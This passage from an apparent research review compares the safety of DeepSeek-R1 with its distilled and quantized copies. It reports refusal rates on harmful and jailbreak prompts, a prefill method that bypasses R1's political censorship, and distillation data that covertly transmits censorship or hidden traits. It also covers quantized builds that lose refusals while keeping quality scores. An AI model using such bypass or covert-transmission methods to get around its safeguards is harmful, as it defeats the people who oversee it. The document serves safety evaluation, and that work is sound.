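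In the code-interpreter results, the reasoning model in both families had a lower share of safe responses. The share was 70.4% for Llama and 43.2% for its distilled version, and 82.2% for V3 and 49.6% for R1. Both reasoning models were trained on the same 800,000 examples, so a plausible common cause is the examples or the long reasoning learned from them.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, found some evidence that the reasoning makes replies less safe. When they forced R1 and the distilled models to leave the reasoning section empty, the replies became safer. Apparently the models still had much of their earlier caution, but their reasoning led them to override it.

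Their main results cover all six distilled models. On StrongReject, a set of 310 harmful requests, R1 gave safe replies to 84.7%, the distilled 70B model to 55.3% and the 1.5B model to 19.2%. But on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, which disguise the harmful request, the 70B model scored 67.2% and R1 62.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The other five scored between 48.8% and 57.2%. (Jiang and colleagues took R1's sampling settings from DeepSeek's official API. If they also sent their prompts there, DeepSeek's filter may have helped R1.)

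They also had GPT-4o compare pairs of replies from the distilled 70B model and related models, using 350 pairs selected with the help of a safety classifier. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave the safer reply in 45.7% of pairs. The distilled model gave the safer reply 76.6% of the time when compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model Meta used to build the Instruct version. So distillation removed some, but not all, of the caution Meta had trained into the model.

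The safety rate also doesn't measure how much harm each unsafe reply could do. In the phishing test, R1 and the distilled model both had a safety rate of zero, but R1 was considerably better at phishing. Zhou and colleagues graded the models' persuasion and other skills in this test from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 2.89, the distilled model 1.96 and Llama 1.61.

### In Chinese, some of the differences reverse

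The China Unicom team whose before-and-after comparison used Instruct models throughout (Zhang and colleagues) tested the distilled models on CHiSafetyBench, which is built around a Chinese government standard. One part consists of multiple-choice questions about whether content is risky. The team had already tested R1 on the same benchmark in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), so results can be compared across the two papers.

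| Risk category | Six Instruct models, mean | Six distilled models, mean | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distilled 70B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 68.7% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| Violation of values | 82.6% | 84.0% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 64.9% |
| Commercial violations | 83.5% | 86.2% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| Infringement of rights | 77.0% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
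| Security of specific services | 64.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 88.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall | 76.2% | 74.0% | 87.4% | 82.6% | 71.4% |

On average, the distilled models got worse only on discrimination, but the drop there was large. The 7B model fell furthest, from 61.5% to 36.1%. Results varied widely between models. The 14B model got worse in every category, while the 8B Llama model improved from 51.0% to 85.1% on infringement of rights. The team suggests that the Chinese examples in the training text made up for Llama's limited exposure to Chinese.

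Four of the six distilled models beat R1 overall, the opposite of the StrongReject result. This may be partly because of how R1 responds to political questions. One question was whether a man who posts "evidence" that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines is inciting separatism. R1 replied with a statement of China's sovereignty and never chose an option. If the marking counted such replies as wrong, they lowered R1's score. When the team later gave R1 extra safety training, its accuracy on questions about inciting separatism rose by 72 points, more than in any other category.

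The other part of the benchmark consists of risky questions that a model should decline. R1 declined 67.6% of them, and the distilled models declined between 55.1% and 62.9%. The 70B model was slightly safer on these questions than the Llama model it was built from. It declined 55.1% of them, compared with Llama's 52.5%, and gave harmful replies to 3.5%, compared with Llama's 6.9%.

A distilled model may be safer or less safe than R1 depending on the language and the kind of question, so nobody could estimate its safety by subtracting a fixed amount from R1's.

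### A Llama model's result under R1's name

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) tested a model it called DeepSeek-R1 with 1,260 unsafe prompts, three for every combination of 14 topics, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. Testing began on January 28, 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1. The model gave 151 confirmed unsafe replies (12.0%), compared with 15 (1.2%) for OpenAI's o3-mini.

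The model was the distilled Llama, listed in the abstract as the "70b version". Arrieta and colleagues describe it as the second-largest of DeepSeek's first reasoning models and say that their server, which had one 48 GB graphics card, could not run anything larger. This model needs about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, and they ran it through Ollama, so it was probably also quantized, unless much of it sat in the server's main memory.

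The study ran the distilled Llama with Ollama's default settings, which set the temperature at 0.8, above the range DeepSeek recommends, and stopped each reply at 2,048 tokens, which could cut off the reasoning before any answer appeared. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The study therefore compared an unfiltered, distilled Llama with a filtered commercial service.

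The China Unicom team's paper on the full R1 soon cited the result under the shorter name, listing it among several tests that confirmed safety problems in "DeepSeek-R1".

R1's own figure on these prompts could be higher or lower than 12%, because R1 was much safer than the distilled 70B model on StrongReject but less safe on the cyberattack prompts. The broader conclusion that o3-mini is safer seems to hold for R1 too, though it took a separate test of R1 to establish that. Zhou and colleagues found o3-mini safer than both R1 and the distilled model on all four of their tests. On AIR-Bench, for example, 70.1% of o3-mini's replies were safe, compared with 51.6% of R1's and 46.0% of the distilled model's.

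### Political refusals mostly did not pass to the distilled models

R1 has a distinctive way of avoiding political questions. It leaves its reasoning section empty, then gives a stock statement praising China or, less often, declines to answer. This can happen even when the question has nothing to do with China. When Zhou and colleagues asked why purple carrots should not get American visas, R1's answer began with the statement that China consistently advocates the principle of equality.

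Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that triggered this behaviour. They started from subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, discarded any prompt that one of three Western models treated as harmful, and kept those that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on the set is therefore 100% by construction. On 2,880 new questions, it still censored more than 90% of those in each of 86 topic areas, out of 96.

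The distilled models censored almost none of the 10,030 prompts. Rates ranged from 0.15% for the 70B model to 0.30%, about 30 prompts, for the 32B model. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4%.

The reasoning habit may explain this too. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated where necessary, and R1 then gave a full answer to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. The distilled models learned mainly from examples with long reasoning, so they may simply start reasoning and then answer.

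Distillation can transmit censorship despite these low rates. In a separate experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 stock answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 10, it censored 82%. The censorship also spread to other political topics, but benchmark scores barely changed. GPQA-Diamond was 41.9% without the stock answers and 43.4% with 30 of them. Whether a distilled model censors therefore depends on its training text, which a developer could change without any visible loss of ability.

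These measurements detect refusals and stock statements, so they would miss a slanted answer that a distilled model gives after reasoning at length. They also cover the distilled models only in English, and CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that a model can behave quite differently in Chinese. Tests through DeepSeek's API don't make up for the lack of Chinese tests. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics this way, nearly all in Chinese, but DeepSeek's service returned an error message for some of them that no downloaded model would produce.

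R1's name clearly did pass to the distilled models through the text. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, a distilled model asked about Tiananmen Square begins its reasoning by identifying itself as DeepSeek-R1. So asking a model what it is would not have prevented the mix-up over the 12%.

### Traits hidden in innocuous text

A model can also pick up traits from text that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In the basic experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model trained on the remaining replies often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal.

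In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. If two networks begin with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the text is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which the student learns a direction in the network's internal activity that acts in place of the teacher's instruction. Part of that direction is unique to one model, so text from another model transmits it less reliably.

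R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its distilled models were trained from Qwen and Llama models. Because these starting models differ, hidden traits should hardly pass from R1 to the distilled models, based on the original evidence.

Later work has weakened this conclusion without overturning it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists and counted those that favoured the target animal more than any student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students passed this test, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which has a different architecture, 14% passed, which is well above chance. The median rise among those students was 2.5 points, and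 one student rose by 18.9 points. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

The training method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from low-rank adapters, which adjust a network through a small number of extra weights. If so, fully trained models would be safe from it. Feng and colleagues found that after training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. But they also found that full training can pass on the trait when there is far more data, and Tang and colleagues passed on a trait by fully training a Pythia model. DeepSeek used about 31 times as many examples as Feng and colleagues' experiment, so we can't assume it used too little data for full training to pass on a trait.

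Written reasoning may also pass more from teacher to student than lists of numbers do. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments where preferences did pass between model families through ordinary prose, even though researchers had filtered out any mention of those preferences. Later investigation found that the prose still contained faint traces of them, which people and judge models could often detect. DeepSeek's filter, which mainly checked that solutions were correct and readable, would not have removed such traces.

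A hidden trait of R1 is therefore unlikely to reappear at full strength in a distilled Qwen or Llama model, though a weak version might. A hidden trait is more likely to come from the starting model, because the distilled model began with all of its weights. To check the distilled 32B model for hidden traits, tests of Qwen2.5-32B are probably a better place to start than tests of R1.

The risk could be greater for models made by newer methods. Tang and colleagues also studied distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Preferences passed from teacher to student more consistently, and with less training, than through number lists.

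### Later releases have the same name and different behaviour

All these safety and censorship studies tested distilled models from the January 2025 release. None of the figures above apply to the later distilled Qwen3-8B, Ollama's default, which has a different starting model and a different teacher, R1-0528.

Outsiders have also published altered versions of these models. The China Unicom team trained R1 and the six distilled models on about 50,000 more examples of safety instructions and reasoning, and released them with "Safe" added to their names. The distilled models' average accuracy at recognising risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, and the share of risky questions they declined rose from 59.4% to 66.9%. Their reasoning scores changed much less, and no model lost more than 3.1 points on MATH-500. The search company Perplexity retrained the full R1 to remove its political censorship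 and released it as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no censored replies from it on their 10,030 prompts.

### What a decisive comparison would need

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a proper test of inheritance. They gave the same prompts to R1, a distilled model and the model it was trained from, but did this for only one of the six distilled models. The other five were trained from base models, which had no training as assistants, so a change in refusals would be hard to interpret. An evaluator could instead train two copies of one of those base models, one on R1's examples and the other on the same number of correct solutions from another reasoning model. If both copies became equally unsafe, the cause would be training on long reasoning in general, and R1's own safety record would be irrelevant.

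The prompts should include plain harmful requests, disguised ones and political questions, in both Chinese and English, since the direction of the difference has varied with all of these. The evaluator should run every model without filters and use the same judge throughout.

An evaluator would need more than one reply per prompt. In the sampled runs by Jiang and colleagues, 60.0% of the distilled 70B model's replies to StrongReject prompts were safe, but all five replies were safe for only 33.3% of the prompts. The evaluator would also need repeated runs of R1 to measure how much its own results vary from run to run.

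The test would also have to be larger than most so far, such as StrongReject, which has 310 prompts. If a distilled model and R1 had the same true refusal rate but differed on 30% of prompts, an evaluator collecting one reply to each prompt would need about 1,000 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within five percentage points.

Only DeepSeek could provide safety scores for Dev3. This model learned from the same examples as the distilled models, but it is as large as R1 and lacks only the final round of reinforcement learning. Its scores would help to show how much of the distilled models' weakness comes from missing that round and how much from being small.

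## Do quantized copies keep the original's abilities?

A quantized copy has the original's weights, slightly rounded, so its scores should stay much closer to the original's than a distilled model's. At eight bits per weight, the difference is usually too small to matter. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions on 32 benchmarks. The 8-bit version scored higher on 17 and lower on 15, and its average was 0.06 points higher. Only three scores differed by more than two points, all on samples of at most 541 questions.

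### R1 and V3 at four bits and below

The full R1 takes up about 670 GB in the 8-bit form that DeepSeek released, too much for a typical server with eight graphics cards. A team at China Unicom tested smaller copies on nine benchmarks (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*). They compared the copies with DeepSeek's official API, sampling four answers to most of the harder questions and eight to each AIME 2024 question.

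| Version of R1 | Bits per weight | File size | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 8 | about 670 GB | 77.5% | 69.6% | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.82 | 377 GB | 75.4% | 70.0% | 62.4% | 82.7% |
| Q3_K_M | 3.81 | 298 GB | 72.5% | 65.8% | 62.0% | 81.4% |
| China Unicom's 3-bit mix | 3.59 | 281 GB | 75.4% | 69.0% | 63.2% | 83.0% |
| Unsloth's 2-bit mix | 2.70 | 212 GB | 75.8% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 82.6% |

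The 4-bit copy lost 0.8 points on average. Its largest loss, 2.1 points on AIME, was slightly smaller than the gap between DeepSeek's published score for R1 (79.8%) and the score Zhao and colleagues got from DeepSeek's API.

The gap between the published and measured scores was much wider for DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA. DeepSeek had published 59.1%, but Zhao and colleagues got 52.2% from the 8-bit model through Tencent's API and 52.0% from their 4-bit copy. Going from 8 to 4 bits therefore accounted for only 0.2 points of the 7.1-point gap, but anyone comparing the 4-bit copy with the published figure would have blamed quantization for all of it.

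How a build distributes its bits can affect its scores more than how many bits it has. China Unicom's 3-bit mix, which gives more bits to parts of the network that are small or especially sensitive to rounding, is smaller than llama.cpp's standard Q3_K_M but scored 1.6 points higher on average. The company Unsloth does something similar in its 2-bit mix, using 2-bit weights mostly in R1's "experts". These sub-networks hold most of the model's weights, but only a few of them run for each token.

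A more uniform 2-bit build did far worse, lowering the mean score of V3-0324, an updated V3, from 76.7% to 65.9% and its AIME score from 57.9% to 31.3%. Zhao and colleagues didn't quantize R1 this way, so the difference in models could explain part of the contrast with Unsloth's file.

The distilled 32B Qwen model also lost little accuracy when quantized. Its mean score was 77.8% at 16 bits, 77.9% at four and 77.4% at three. On GPQA, the 8-bit copy scored three points below the 4-bit one, presumably by chance, so any single score is weak evidence.

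### Where the losses concentrate

Quantization lowers small models' scores more than large models'. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, measured R1-distilled models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Storing the weights in four bits lowered the 1.5B Qwen model's average score by 1.4 points and the 32B model's by 0.8. At three bits, the 1.5B model lost more than 10 points and the 32B model about 3.

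*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the same pattern for the developer's own GGUF builds of a newer model family, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 32B model lost nothing at any quantization level. At Q4_K_M, the 7B model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7B model 6.9 and the 0.9B model 5.3. So "4-bit is nearly lossless" is a fair summary for large models but not for the small ones that people run on phones.

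Small models can lose knowledge when quantized and still write fluently. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 sets of builds to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At Q2_K, every model under two billion weights failed to define 20% to 67% of the words it had defined correctly at its baseline precision. One wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", which is grammatical but misuses "dirge". At Q4_K_M, models with a billion weights or more lost almost nothing on this test.

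Singh and colleagues also checked perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, which people often use to judge quantized files. Perplexity rose by similar amounts in two Q2_K builds, 44.7% and 47.6%, but one build lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other lost 43.6%.

Quantization lowers performance more on hard tasks than on easy ones. When Liu and colleagues quantized the distilled 32B model to four bits throughout, including the intermediate values it computes, it lost 4.2 points on a set of AIME problems, 1.4 on MATH-500 and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that, for code, four-bit copies mostly wrote correct programs as often as the originals, and the significant changes were concentrated in the most complex Python benchmark. These included declines, but one quantization method significantly improved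 a model's results there.

A quantization method that doesn't suit a model can do far more damage than you would expect from the number of bits. Liu and colleagues stored the distilled 7B model's cache in four bits and left its weights unchanged. The model's average score fell by 1.7 points with one method, but from 63.3% to 6.3% with another, because two parts of the model contain extremely large values that the second method couldn't handle. The second method worked well on the 14B and 32B models.

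### Longer reasoning and abandoned answers

Reasoning models may also fail to stop reasoning at very low precision. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) made a 3-bit AWQ copy of the distilled 1.5B Qwen model. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. A 3-bit GPTQ copy scored 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens.

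They then sorted the wrong answers with GPT-5's help. The original made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer and then dropped it. The AWQ copy made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. The two versions' predictions differed least for mathematical symbols and most for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. These words tend to come up where the original gives several possible next words similar probabilities, so a small rounding error can change which word it picks.

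To test this explanation, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the probability of 50 such words while the model was writing. This raised the AWQ copy's accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 14.2% without retraining, so a good part of the ability had survived in the weights.

Liu and colleagues found that quantized copies with small losses in accuracy reasoned for about as long as the originals, and that only aggressive quantization lengthened the reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports longer and more repetitive reasoning in low-bit copies of models with 4 to 30 billion weights. An evaluator who caps the length of replies will therefore cut off a low-bit copy more often than the original and count some unfinished answers as wrong.

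### The Ollama census

These studies tested builds that researchers had made or chosen. Patodiya instead ran every eligible build that people can download from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library. To be eligible, a build had to follow instructions, write code, be labeled with its quantization level and take up no more than 8 GB. Of the 305 eligible builds, 291 were quantized.

Patodiya first tested each build on 15 tasks from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with strict tests. Each of 23 working builds of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved all 15 tasks, so a build that failed nearly all of them was probably broken. Patodiya flagged a build if it solved at most two when higher-precision builds of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then ran the flagged builds on all 164 tasks and classed any that solved fewer than 10% as non-functional.

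All seven suspect files failed the longer test. Patodiya investigated five of them further but did not rebuild the two Llama files, whose original weights are behind a licence agreement.

| Build | Tasks solved by Ollama's file, of 164 | Tasks solved by calibrated builds at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q2_K | 0 | 102–113 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q3_K_M | 0 | 76–125 |
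| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q3_K_L | 0 | 77–86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, q2_K | 0 | 34–37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, q2_K | 0 | screen only: 1 of 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, q3_K_S | 6 | screen only: 4 of 15 |

The broken builds ran at normal speed and gave no error message. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, the q2_K build of Qwen produced unrelated words. The q3_K_M build wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what the function should do, but no code to do it.

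Ollama's builds didn't work because the recipe used to quantize them didn't suit these models, not because the files were corrupted. The first version of Patodiya's study called them defective conversions, but it had compared them with another uploader's working builds, which came from a different recipe. For the later version, Patodiya quantized the developers' original weights at the same levels by the plain method, without sample text, and compared every tensor (block of numbers) with Ollama's files. All 434 tensors in each of the four Qwen builds matched. The Phi build matched too, once Patodiya had allowed for a change in llama.cpp's default mix of types.

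Calibration on sample text with an importance matrix partly restored most of them. With the weights, software and mix of types unchanged, it raised the number of tasks solved by Patodiya's own builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four levels. (The table's wider ranges include other people's builds, some of which differ in more than calibration.) The library's 4-bit build solved 132. The calibrated 2-bit builds did better than Patodiya's calibrated 3-bit ones, and nobody has explained why.

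A user also could not have predicted the failures from the quantization method. The same uncalibrated method produced working 2-bit and 3-bit builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family. llama.cpp requires an importance matrix for its lowest quantization levels, but not for Q2_K or Q3_K.

A checksum can confirm that a download is the file the uploader made, and a rebuild like Patodiya's can confirm that the file came from the released weights. Five of these files would pass both checks but can't write a one-line function. Finding such failures requires running the file, and the 15-task screen took a median of 30 seconds per build.

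Seven builds failed, or 2.3% of the total. All seven were among the 48 builds that combined a quantization level between q2_K and q3_K_L with a model of at most four billion weights, so the failure rate in that group was 14.6%. Most users won't encounter these failures, because Ollama's default download for many popular models is a Q4_K_M build. Patodiya also ran a longer test on 66 builds that had passed the screen, and all of them worked.

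But the screen detects only near-total failure at Python. The q2_K build of the 1.5B Qwen model passed it by solving 13 of 15 tasks, then solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, while a 4-bit build solved 28. Patodiya's method also misses models that do badly at every precision. All 12 builds of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, including the unquantized one, solved between one and six of the 15 tasks. These builds are among the 26 that lack the setting for splitting text into tokens, but Patodiya did not establish that this caused the low scores.

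Two community builds of a larger DeepSeek-Coder model came without a chat template, so the software used a generic one. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101.

### Level scores, different answers

Dutta and colleagues showed that many of a model's answers can change while its average score stays steady. They called each change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. Researchers have since examined how many flips quantization causes and how many would have happened anyway.

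Blagojevich and Sunderland compared quantized and 16-bit versions of two models on the same 2,400 decisions, using the same engine. The models only pick from a list, so a decision counted as changed whenever the model picked a different option. The 8-bit GGUF builds changed 0.9% of the smaller model's decisions and 1.0% of the larger one's. Builds in FP8, another 8-bit format, changed 2.1% and 1.6%, and the Q4_K_M builds changed 5.8% and 3.5%. Restarts, engine swaps and other disturbances unrelated to quantization changed at most 0.92%. The FP8 and Q4_K_M builds changed clearly more decisions than any of these disturbances, while the 8-bit GGUF builds changed clearly more than most of them but not clearly more than the largest.

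Two versions of a model with the same accuracy can get different questions right, but only up to a limit. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if both versions have accuracy *a*, the share of questions both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2*a* − 1) to *a*. If both score 60%, this overlap could be as small as 20% of the questions, with another 40% flipping from right to wrong and 40% from wrong to right. The total share of flips therefore can't exceed twice the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*, which is 80% at an accuracy of 60% but only 10% at an accuracy of 95%.

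The paper's experiments are less convincing than its proof. It treats an agreement score of 68.2% as a flip rate of 31.8%, which counts questions that both versions got wrong as flips. Given the reported accuracies of 80.8% for the original and 71.0% for the eight-bit copy, the true flip rate is 15.4%. Even that probably overstates the effect of quantization. Accuracy was no lower at four bits (71.2%) than at eight, so the drop from the original probably came from some other difference in how the original was run.

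Uploaders can report how far a build has moved from the original using *total variation*, a better measure than accuracy. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the original gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the copy gives them 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05. The total variation is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.04, and the top choice has changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average total variation of 4% typically means that about 4% of top choices differ.

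Compression reports give KL divergence more often than total variation. Both measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. Felicio compared pairs of compressors tested on different models and texts, where one compressor clearly changed more decisions than the other. Ranking by KL divergence put 11% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation.

Flips matter more when the model writes at length, because one different word can change everything after it. Dutta and colleagues found flips on 12% to 30% of GSM8K arithmetic problems, which take several steps, but only 2% to 4% on a set of trivia questions. They also had GPT-4 grade two-turn conversations, and copies with many flips scored noticeably lower than their originals despite similar benchmark accuracy.

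### When the original is already quantized

Most of these comparisons treat a 16-bit model as the original, but some developers release low-precision weights as the main version. DeepSeek released R1 with 8-bit weights, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.6 with weights in INT4, a 4-bit whole-number format. The Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K2.6*, describes this as "native" quantization and gives a GPQA-Diamond score of 90.5%. The INT4 release is therefore the original, and users have no better 16-bit version to go back to.

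Ordinary quantization rounds a model's weights after training, when they can no longer adapt. Developers can instead use *quantization-aware training*, which includes the rounding in training so that the weights adapt to it.

Converting a native 4-bit model to 16 bits makes the file up to four times as large but can't add information, and at best the weights keep the same values. Converting it to another 4-bit format usually changes the weights, because the two formats can represent different values. Suppose the release stores three weights as 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7, using a step of 0.1, and the new format has a step of 0.12. The nearest available values are 0.12, −0.36 and 0.72, so all three weights change. A Q4_K_M build of Kimi K2.6 is therefore a variant, just as a Q4_K_M build of R1 is, and it needs to be compared with the INT4 release.

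A host's "4-bit" label may also leave out how many bits the model's intermediate values use. *K2-Horizon* reports tests of three versions of a 375-billion-weight model, all with the same 4-bit weights. The average score over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit intermediate values, fell by 0.07 with 8-bit ones, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit ones.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Evaluators who test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually test the original. Since quantized copies seldom do much better than the original and sometimes do much worse, the original's score is a reasonable estimate of the most a copy can do. But a copy will get some tasks right that the original got wrong, so a 4-bit copy might succeed at a particular attack that the original failed.

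None of these studies ran hacking or biology tests on quantized copies. Successful attacks take long reasoning and many steps, so the losses from quantization might be closer to those on AIME than to those on multiple-choice questions, but this would need to be tested.

Compression also lets people with modest hardware run stronger models. Liu and colleagues found that a 3-bit copy of the distilled 32B model takes up about as much space as the 7B model at 16 bits, roughly 14.5 GB, and scores about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Someone with a single graphics card therefore gains much more ability by fitting in a larger model than they lose to rounding.

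A low score on a low-bit copy is weak evidence that a model is safe. Ollama's q2_K build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored zero on HumanEval+, and an evaluator who tested only that build might have concluded that the model can't program at two bits. When quantized to the same level with calibration, the model solved up to 113 tasks. Patodiya notes that an earlier study also measured 0% for this model at q2_K through Ollama, on a different coding test, and attributed the result to the precision.

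Faults in the set-up can have the same effect. *GSQ* (2026) introduces a quantization method and tests a 2-bit copy of Kimi K2.5 on agent tasks. It reports that chat templates often failed with GGUF builds and that Kimi K2.5 ran too slowly in this form for harder tests. Before treating a low score as evidence of a limit in the weights, an evaluator should at least try a calibrated build with the right template and enough room for the reasoning to finish. A high score needs less caution, because if a 2-bit copy can carry out an attack, anyone with the weights can get at least that level of capability from them.

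## Do quantized copies keep the original's refusals?

At eight bits per weight, quantized copies have refused about as often as their originals in almost every test so far. At four bits, some copies refuse much less, a few refuse more, and many hardly change. Neither the number of bits nor a good quality score has reliably predicted which copies change. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and two 2026 studies got conflicting results for Llama-3.2-3B.

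### Copies that lose refusals but keep their quality

Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* covers 51 versions of six models with one to about seven billion weights. Six versions were baselines, and the other 45 were made up of 34 GGUF, five AWQ and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar gave every version ordinary tasks, such as summarising and writing code, and harmful requests, including some from AdvBench, a public set of plainly harmful instructions.

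Under Kadadekar's rule, a build is a "hidden danger" if its quality score is no more than two points below the baseline's and its refusal rate is at least ten points lower. A team that tested safety only if a quality check showed a problem would probably release such a build. Nine builds met both conditions, and a tenth narrowly missed because its quality fell by 2.1 points. Refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points across the ten. Four are shown here, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference answer.

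| Build | Change in quality, points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, and the two builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals. The six Q4_K_M builds did far better. None of their refusal rates changed by more than 2.73 points, as scored by the judge model, though one build still failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, a longer account of the same experiments, calls AWQ and GPTQ "categorically more dangerous" than Q4_K_M on these models.

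These losses are too large to be explained by chance. The changes in the table are all multiples of 1/220, so each rate probably comes from 220 prompts. If a tenth of the outcomes changed at random in either direction, the rate would typically move by about two percentage points.

A more serious worry is that the results may depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them by searching for typical wording and by using a judge model, and the two rates differed by 65 percentage points for one build. The builds that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, so the search could have missed some of them. But the judge found that refusal rates changed by up to 57 points among the AWQ builds and 51 among the GPTQ builds. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, it agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds stayed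 in the same category.

Other automated graders agree much less. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* reports a kappa of 0.147 between dedicated safety classifiers and judge models, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On AdvBench, kappa was 0.013. Refusal rates from different studies therefore shouldn't be compared unless the same grader produced them.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

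Kaya tested three chat models, each with three to four billion weights, and wrote down the main tests before collecting data for them. Each 4-bit copy received the same prompts as its original in two settings.

In one test of 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy stopped complying with 54 of the prompts and started complying with 13 others. An 8-bit copy showed no significant shift.

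The 4-bit copy was more cautious than the original but no better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

In the other setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. This tests how easily a model can recover once a reply has gone wrong. The original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time, and its 4-bit copy did so 24.2% of the time. Llama's rate did not change in this setting, and Qwen2.5-3B's did not change significantly on the jailbreak prompts, so an auditor who used only one setting would have missed one of the two shifts.

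The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either setting. On Kaya's first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy had complied 10.0 points more often than the original, which on its own would have looked like clear damage. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

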